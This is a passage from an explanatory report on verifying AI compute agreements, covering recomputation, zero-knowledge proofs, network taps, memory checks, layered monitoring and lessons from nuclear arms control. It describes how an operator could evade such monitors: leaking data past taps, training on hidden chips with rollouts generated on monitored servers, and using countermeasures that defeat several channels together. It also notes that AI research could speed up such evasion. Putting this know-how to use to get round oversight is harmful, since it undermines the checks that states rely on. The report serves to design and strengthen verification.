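An operator that knows the design can build a copy and practise attacks on it in private. But a real attack has to defeat several independent devices at once, and a single failure may expose the operator. The monitor can also test old records with new software, so the operator would have to anticipate methods that do not exist yet.

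The design still has large gaps. The operator might get information past the taps by radio or through the power lines, and Cankaya aims to limit such leaks to less than a few kilobits a second rather than eliminate them. Guards and sensors have to watch the building continuously. Training is harder to cover than inference because the chips exchange far more data. The monitor would have to enclose a whole training cluster in one unit or sample the very fast links inside it, and engineers are still testing whether they can tap such links reliably.

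### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could replace the isolated room. The operator attaches a short proof to a result, and anyone can verify that a specified computation produced the result without seeing the model or the private data. Verifying such a proof takes seconds at most, but producing it takes a long time, and Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain why in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*.

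The operator first turns the computation into equations between whole numbers and commits to the weights and intermediate values. Most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication, and each entry in the result is a long sum. A procedure called sumcheck tests a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n rounds, so a billion terms take about 30 rounds. In each round, the verifier sends a random number, and the operator must give an answer that fits its earlier ones. If the claimed sum is wrong, the operator will almost certainly fail the test. The verifier does little work, but the operator must process all the remaining terms in every round.

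The table gives figures reported for different hardware, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The last two rows come from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

| What the proof covers | Model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|
| One pass over 2,048 tokens (word fragments) | 13 billion weights | 13 minutes |
| One LoRA fine-tuning step | 3–13 billion weights | 2–4 minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step |
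| A finished model's score on 512 tokens | 1.1–13 billion weights | 41–131 seconds, main operations only |
| One full training step | VGG-11, a small image network | About 15 minutes |

Inference proofs are getting faster. *Sable* (2026) reports proving times of 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per weight and token for the system in the first row, and 0.48 to 0.75 for its own. Part of the improvement comes from faster hardware, and Sable does not yet keep the weights secret. FlashProve does keep them secret, and takes 0.56 picoseconds on an H100. Running the model takes about two operations per weight and token, or 0.002 picoseconds on an H100 at full speed, so proving still takes roughly 280 times as long.

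Random sampling makes even the older proofs practical for inference. Cankaya considers 200,000 GPUs that answer 17 billion requests a day with a model of 13 billion weights. If 100 further GPUs produce about 11,000 proofs a day and none fails, the monitor can be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of the requests broke the rules. That could still be almost 5 million requests a day. A model 100 times larger would need ten times as many GPUs for the same number of proofs, if the computation per proof keeps growing as slowly as it has in tests.

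The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls training substantially harder to prove than inference because it takes so long and often involves randomness. If the factor of 1,000 for fine-tuning also applied to a frontier run, proving every step of a twelve-day run would occupy the same chips for about 33 years. Proving 300 randomly drawn steps of the 100-day run would take about 3.5 percent of the run's computing, but nobody has proved a single training step at that scale.

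Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by having the developer prove how well the finished model does on test questions. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the questions, so it cannot tailor the model to them. But the proof does not cover how the developer trained the model, so it cannot show that a training run stayed below a computing limit.

Other methods give up some certainty for speed. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a system that commits to a computation by a model of 7 billion weights in 5.8 milliseconds, while a full zero-knowledge proof for the same model takes 388 seconds. The verifier has to accept weaker assumptions than those of standard cryptography.

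Even a flawless proof covers only the equations the two sides agreed on. The systems that Xia and colleagues measured convert the model to whole numbers first, so the proof applies to a slightly different copy from the one that serves users. A proof could in principle reproduce the original rounding, but Cankaya considers this an open problem.

### What a passed audit guarantees

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which describes the kind of tap Cankaya wants to use, distinguishes three goals. Correctness means the operator did the declared work as declared. Compliance means the declared work was allowed. Comprehensiveness means the operator did no other work.

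Recomputation and zero-knowledge proofs establish that declared records are correct. If 300 randomly drawn records all pass, the monitor can be 95 percent confident that less than 1 percent of the declared records are false. This assumes that nobody can find two records with the same hash, that the operator could not predict the draw, that the checking machines or proofs are sound, and that a false record always fails. Once the monitor has a correct record, it can examine the contents to check compliance.

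Neither method can show that an operator has declared all of its work. Suppose two operators do identical declared work, and one of them also has a secret cluster. Both send the same hashes and pass the same tests, so the monitor cannot tell them apart from their records. This remains true even if the monitor repeats every declared computation or receives a perfect proof of each one.

The same gap exists on known chips. If the declared work accounts for only 60 percent of a server's capacity, the records do not show what the server did with the other 40 percent. A tap limits what the server can send out, but the server might still do undeclared work and keep the results in its memory.

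### Closing the gap

Detecting undeclared chips at unknown sites requires a complete inventory. Shavit proposes an international directory that lists the owner of every AI chip from the factory onwards and is updated after each sale. Inspectors would test it by asking to see randomly chosen chips. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the directory would initially be missing perhaps a million older chips.

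The monitor can check the memory of known chips by filling all the free space with random data and then requesting randomly chosen parts of it. If the server has deleted some of the data to make room for hidden work, it cannot return those parts. If it has moved the data elsewhere, it answers late, because fetching data from another server takes 1 to 2 microseconds, compared with about 0.1 for reading its own memory. Monfared and colleagues describe a similar test that shows whether data are still in a GPU's own memory. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a monitor can tell neighbouring servers apart in this way over a network. Filling a unit's working memory would also interrupt its normal work for tens of minutes, and filling its disks would take hours.

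Physical metering is the other option on known chips. A current probe like Kimpson's can reveal undeclared work, but a power meter alone could miss a good deal of it, according to the bound Kimpson and colleagues calculated.

### Reinforcement learning with little communication

Many proposals for monitoring inference servers assume that slow links between the servers prevent an operator from using them for training. In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, Clymer (2026) objects that slow links may hardly slow reinforcement learning, because much of that training consists of inference, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer scores the attempts. An operator could generate attempts on monitored servers and calculate the changes to the weights on a small number of hidden chips. Clymer assumes that a developer could hide 5 percent of its computing power, and cites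 research suggesting that training on only the most informative 5 percent of attempts works almost as well as using them all.

Clymer argues that any one of three measures would probably make this impractical with current algorithms:

- The monitor accounts for more than 95 percent of the computing or memory on the known servers, so that little is left for hidden work.
- It wipes the servers' memory every few minutes. At 100 kilobytes a second, loading even a small model of 3 gigabytes takes more than eight hours, so the operator could never finish.
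- It repeats the servers' work so precisely that less than 0.01 percent of their output could carry hidden data. For current prototypes, Clymer puts the figure at 1 percent.

Clymer knew of no prototype that met any of these thresholds. After further discussions, he added a note to the post saying he thought developers could build such measures at short notice and would probably have prototypes of some within months. He considered memory checks and repeated computation the most workable. Exact recomputation of the kind Cankaya describes would meet the third threshold if it worked on real servers under normal load.

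The first threshold depends on how many chips are hidden. Clymer chose 95 percent because secret work on the known servers would then add no more than the hidden chips could do. If only 1.5 percent of chips were hidden, as the AI Futures Project estimates for Plan A, the monitor would have to account for 98.5 percent by the same reasoning. But an operator with so few hidden chips could also process fewer of the attempts.

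A reader of the post objected that repeating the work seems to require giving a rival the model's weights. Clymer agreed that this was a big drawback and pointed to research on splitting a model into a small private part and a larger part that is useless without it. Cankaya's isolated room also addresses the objection, since the weights never leave the operator's building.

All three measures work only as long as training needs much more communication than inference does. Clymer guesses that developers would need at least a year to find algorithms that get around the measures, if such algorithms exist, but possibly much less if AI systems did the research.

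## Layered monitoring and precedents from arms control

An employee or a power meter may still expose an operator that evades recomputation. Designers of AI treaties therefore combine methods, and Koopmanschap and Barten found that eight published proposals rely on largely the same ones. Combining methods makes monitoring much stronger only if the methods fail for different reasons.

### The six layers

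Baker and colleagues sort the main methods into six layers. Each layer is a set of similar mechanisms that, if it worked fully, could verify an agreement on its own, covering both declared work and undeclared compute.

| Layer | What it can catch when the others fail | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | False statements about the code and data a chip ran | On sale in weak forms; secure ones may mean replacing chips |
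| Network taps | Traffic that does not fit the declared work, even if the chip's own logs are false | Some could go onto existing hardware; the strongest need redesigned equipment |
| Analog sensors (such as power meters) with recomputation | Undeclared work that uses power or time | Could go onto existing hardware; technical problems remain |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation a willing employee knows about | Could start with little preparation; effect unclear |
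| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between employees who mean to keep quiet | Could start with little preparation; effect unclear |
| National intelligence | Any violation, even without the operator's cooperation | In use already; effect unclear |

The table omits satellite images because Baker and colleagues count them among 15 supplements, which are too narrow or too easy to evade to form a layer. Supplements are still useful because avoiding one can expose an operator to a stronger method. For example, an operator that builds underwater to avoid satellites may have to hire one of the few companies with the right experience, and that company's employees may reveal the project.

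Baker and colleagues expect that operators will probably be able to get round all three hardware layers until research has advanced substantially. Chip security has a poor record. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and related protections. Engineers usually cannot repair a flaw in finished silicon, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate devices are easier to replace, but precise readings might require one for every chip. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that expert estimates for hardware-based verification between states range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

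Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, are more hopeful about devices outside the chip and less hopeful about personnel-based checks. They think engineers might design, build and install such devices within several months of focused work, whereas new features inside chips would take several years. They conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort, even under some pessimistic assumptions, such as that an operator can spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency. They consider personnel-based checks too unreliable to be an independent "load-bearing" part of an agreement, whereas such checks make up three of the six layers in Baker and colleagues' scheme.

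The reports otherwise agree on a good deal, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because they share a co-author, Miles Brundage, and both lead authors took part in the expert roundtable behind the UN brief.

### When another channel helps

If three monitoring channels each miss 30 percent of violations and fail independently, 2.7 percent of violations (0.3³) get past all three. Harack and colleagues give a similar example with two independent mechanisms, in which an operator with a 20 percent chance of getting past one and a 5 percent chance of getting past the other has a 1 percent chance of getting past both.

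Now suppose the operator has a single countermeasure that defeats all three channels in 20 percent of cases, and that the channels fail independently in the rest. The share of violations that all of them miss is

s + (1 − s)mⁿ = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3³ ≈ 0.22,

where s is the share of cases in which the common countermeasure works, m is each channel's miss rate in the remaining cases, and n is the number of channels. The monitor now misses 22 percent of violations, about eight times as many as before. A fourth channel with the same weakness would lower this only to 21 percent, and a hundred channels would still miss 20 percent. Halving s would lower it to 12 percent.

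Testing each channel separately doesn't show whether the channels fail together. Three channels that each miss 30 percent in their own tests would together miss only 2.7 percent if their failures were independent, but about 20 percent if a common countermeasure accounted for 20 of those 30 points. To find out its combined miss rate, a monitor has to test all its channels at once against the same operator.

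More channels also mean more false alarms. If each of three channels independently flags 1 percent of compliant sites by mistake, a monitor that acts on any alarm will wrongly suspect about 3 percent of them. Requiring two channels to agree reduces this to 0.03 percent, but even with independent channels the monitor then misses 22 percent of violations instead of 2.7 percent.

Extra channels help only if they cover the route the operator takes. Baker and colleagues call the least protected route the "weak link". If three channels watch the known clusters and together miss 2.7 percent of violations, but the search for hidden clusters misses 30 percent, an informed operator will build a hidden cluster. The system then misses about 30 percent, no matter how good the checks at known sites are.

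### What the layers have in common

The six layers provide less protection than six independent layers would, because some of them could fail together. The chip features, taps and sensors are all inside the operator's building, where the operator supplies the electricity and employs the guards. The taps and sensors may also send their readings to the same trusted cluster for analysis, so one flaw in that cluster could disable both layers.

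All three hardware layers also need an inventory, because nobody can attach a meter to a chip without knowing where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, which covered only large sites, had located 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips at specific facilities. It had traced 15.7 million chips to a company. Of the rest, somewhere between hundreds of thousands and millions had no known owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as the computing needed for a violation falls, the search for hidden chips will fail before the other parts of an agreement.

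Using chips that cannot run without permission still requires an inventory, because somebody must first find the factories that will build in the lock, and perhaps the older clusters that lack it. Baker and colleagues therefore call such locks only partly redundant with other ways of dealing with hidden clusters.

The personnel-based layers share a different weakness. A small, loyal and closely watched team can defeat whistleblower programmes, interviews and human intelligence all at once. All three will also weaken if AI systems take over engineering work and fewer people know what a company is doing.

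Dependence between layers can also help the monitor, because evading one layer can expose a state to another. A state that wants to defeat the hardware checks probably needs specialists in hardware security, and each one it recruits is a potential informant. One academic whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 such specialists, including graduate students.

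### Whistleblowers

The more people know about a violation, the more likely it is that someone will report it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. If 50 people know about a forbidden project and each has an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will is 64 percent. If only ten people know, it is 18 percent.

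A state can watch its employees' screens and block their messages, so Baker and colleagues propose face-to-face contact. The operator would regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building that the monitor secures. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so that the operator could not tell who had reported something. During visits, employees could also check the operator's declarations about their own work, and even someone unaware of the violation might notice that a declaration is false.

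The monitor could also offer whistleblowers money or asylum. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines their tips help bring about, and it awarded them about $600 million in 2023. The whole procedure can be public because only the whistleblower's identity has to stay secret.

Harack and colleagues object that the operator has too many ways to interfere. It can hide the project from everyone in the programme, choose loyal staff, or threaten employees' families, and a monitor cannot practically verify that it has done none of these. They consider whistleblower programmes useful in relatively open settings, such as academic research in open societies, but not for militaries or secret government projects. Their view seems right for a treaty between rivals, where the most worrying project would be a secret one.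 A domestic regulator that watches companies with hundreds of researchers can expect more from its informants.

### The test-ban network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions. It is not yet in force, but its organisation, the CTBTO, already runs a worldwide monitoring network. Sensors pick up waves in the ground and the oceans, low-frequency sound in the air, and traces of radioactive material. The treaty lists the stations, so a state that plans a test knows where they are and what they measure. The planned network has 321 stations and 16 laboratories, and 302 of these facilities had been certified, according to the CTBTO's annual report for 2020 (CTBTO, 2022).

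The CTBTO's monitoring network can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 percent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, according to a 6 February statement (CTBTO, 2026). The network detected all six tests that North Korea has declared. Its method works even though it is public, because an explosion shakes the ground far beyond the borders of the state that sets it off, and that state cannot tamper with instruments in other countries.

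Events below the threshold can remain in dispute. In February 2026, the US official Christopher Yeaw accused China of a secret nuclear test at its Lop Nur site on 22 June 2020. He cited a magnitude 2.75 signal at a station in Kazakhstan, 720 kilometres away (Landay, 2026, *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*). He said China had tried to conceal the test by decoupling, which means setting off the device in a large underground chamber to weaken the shock waves. China denied conducting a test.

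CTBTO (2026) confirmed that the network had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, but said they were far below the threshold and that these data alone could not establish their cause. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian organisation that watches for nuclear tests, told NPR that the ratios of the seismic waves fitted an explosion, but that he could neither confirm nor rule out a test because the signal was weak and came from one station (*U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026). *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that several geological databases showed no seismic event at the site that day.

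A determined state might be able to hide a test above the 500-tonne threshold by decoupling, which means setting off the explosion in a large underground chamber to weaken its signal. The US National Academy of Sciences judged in 2002 that, with the network fully working, a state could not be confident of hiding an underground explosion above one or two kilotons. Larger explosions need larger chambers, which makes them harder to hide. A state might therefore hide a small test even from a network whose methods are public, but it would probably fail to hide one as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

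The United States is still working on that gap. On 30 September 2026, it set off chemical explosives underground to improve its detection of small nuclear tests (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*, 2026). The explosion imitated a decoupled nuclear test (Trevithick, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, 2026). Rahman and Tajdari did much the same with AI chips, recording disguised training and retraining their classifier on it.

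### Equipment that both sides examine

Nuclear inspectors face a harder problem when they have to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead. A radiation detector could help, but its full readings would reveal secrets of the weapon's design. Specialists have therefore developed information barriers, electronics that process the readings internally and show only a green or red light. Britain and Norway began working on one together in 2007.

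The host, who owns the warhead, must check that the device is safe and cannot store or transmit secrets (certification), because a device supplied by the inspector alone might contain a hidden transmitter. The inspector must become confident that the light depends on what is in the container (authentication), because a device supplied by the host alone might always show green.

Designing the device together solves only part of this, because either side could alter a particular copy later. The inspector also can't take the device home to examine it after a measurement, since it may still contain secret readings. One solution is to build several identical copies and let the inspector choose at random which to use and which to dismantle.

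Suppose there are ten copies, and the inspector picks one at random to use and four others to dismantle. If the host has rigged one copy, the inspector has a 10 percent chance of using it and a 40 percent chance of dismantling it. If the host has rigged five, the chance of using a rigged copy rises to 50 percent, but the chance of dismantling at least one is about 98 percent. Both sides can know the full design and procedure, as long as the draw stays secret until the host has handed over the copies.

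Baker and colleagues want to treat network taps and power sensors similarly. The operator would watch the devices being made, scan them and take a random sample apart, while the monitor would rely on enclosures that reveal any tampering.

### The case for secrecy

A monitoring system with public methods can easily keep its random draws and informants' names secret, because each is a small piece of information, like a cryptographic key. It is harder to decide whether a monitor should also keep whole methods secret, as intelligence services do.

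Adding a secret channel can catch more violations than adding a public one. In the earlier calculation, one countermeasure defeats all three public channels in 20 percent of cases, and the operator escapes detection 22 percent of the time. If the monitor adds a fourth channel that the operator doesn't know about, the countermeasure probably doesn't cover it. If that channel also misses 30 percent of violations, independently of the others, only about 7 percent escape. With a public fourth channel that the operator could include in its countermeasure, 21 percent would still escape.

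An operator also has to guard against monitoring methods that may not exist. It might search every delivery for trackers, vet every new employee and avoid discussing the project by telephone, all of which take time and money. Baker and colleagues suggest that it may be ideal to let outsiders vet some details of a monitoring system and keep others confidential, so that both known and unknown mechanisms deter violations.

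The best evidence for the value of intelligence in monitoring comes from nuclear inspections. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work. An inspectorate that relied only on its published procedures would have missed this information or received it later.

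*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, tries to use both kinds of source. It would set up a joint technical body and let the United States and China each run a separate verification effort built on its intelligence services. The joint body would share everything it learned with both countries. The draft also borrows a promise from earlier arms-control treaties not to interfere with the other side's satellites and similar means of observation. This promise protects a state's means of observation without requiring the state to explain how it uses them. START, one of those earlier treaties, also required both sides to broadcast the telemetry from missile tests openly so that the other could read it.

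Harack and colleagues instead want the verification infrastructure to be as open as possible, but would let each state keep private the questions it uses to test AI models.

### What secrecy costs

Outsiders cannot find flaws in a system they cannot examine. One of Baker and colleagues' interviewees described a hardware security laboratory that does about 90 percent of its attack testing on open-source systems, because these are much easier to study and their developers are more willing to make changes. Harack and colleagues advise assuming that any system has security holes unless it has undergone extreme scrutiny for years or decades. A secret detector may therefore have a much higher miss rate than its owner believes. Nobody outside the agency could check the 30 percent assumed in the calculation.

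Secret evidence is also weak as public proof because outsiders cannot check it. In the Lop Nur dispute, Yeaw said he had looked at additional data and saw very little possibility that the event was anything but an explosion. Outside experts could examine the seismic signal, but it did not persuade Dando. The United States may well be right, but other governments must either trust its judgement or wait for better evidence. Under an AI treaty, a state accused of a secret training run would have a strong incentive to call the evidence fabricated.

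The remaining drawback is that a secret channel can stop working suddenly. In the example, the operator's chance of escape would rise from 7 to 21 percent once it learned of the channel and found a way to cover it. The monitor might not notice, since a channel that has stopped working looks much like one that has detected nothing. Using the evidence once can be enough to lose the channel, as the American confrontation with India in 1995 showed. A public method can fail too, but its owner is more likely to hear about the weakness from a researcher before an operator uses it.

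### Where the precedents do not fit AI chips

Monitoring what AI chips are doing requires instruments inside the operator's building, whereas the test-ban network works from outside the suspected country. In this respect, AI monitoring is closer to warhead verification than to the test ban.

Warhead verification, however, deals with far fewer objects and a much simpler question. Inspectors can examine warheads one at a time, and a real warhead gives off the same radiation from one week to the next. There are more than 20 million frontier AI chips, and their work changes from second to second. An information barrier can use very simple electronics, while Cankaya's checking machines need powerful chips.

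AI monitoring must also keep improving just to catch the same violation, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing that a given AI capability needs. A 500-tonne explosion, by contrast, will produce as strong a signal in ten years as it does today.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the more basic objection that arms control relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, while AI has no equivalent method for detecting harmful outcomes in advance. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds that a nuclear inspector can be less capable than the party being inspected, but someone assessing an AI system's capabilities cannot. Both points weaken the case for treaties that limit what AI systems can do. They matter less for compute monitoring, where inspectors count chips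 and measure power, unless a rule depends on what a model has learned.

Arms-control institutions have also taken a long time to build. Ansari notes that the nuclear non-proliferation regime took decades and still has significant gaps. States can decline the International Atomic Energy Agency's most intrusive inspections because the protocol that allows them is voluntary. Thirty years after the test-ban treaty opened for signature, nine states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have still not ratified it. Until they do, inspectors cannot use the treaty's provision for on-site inspections to visit a place like Lop Nur and find out what caused a signal.
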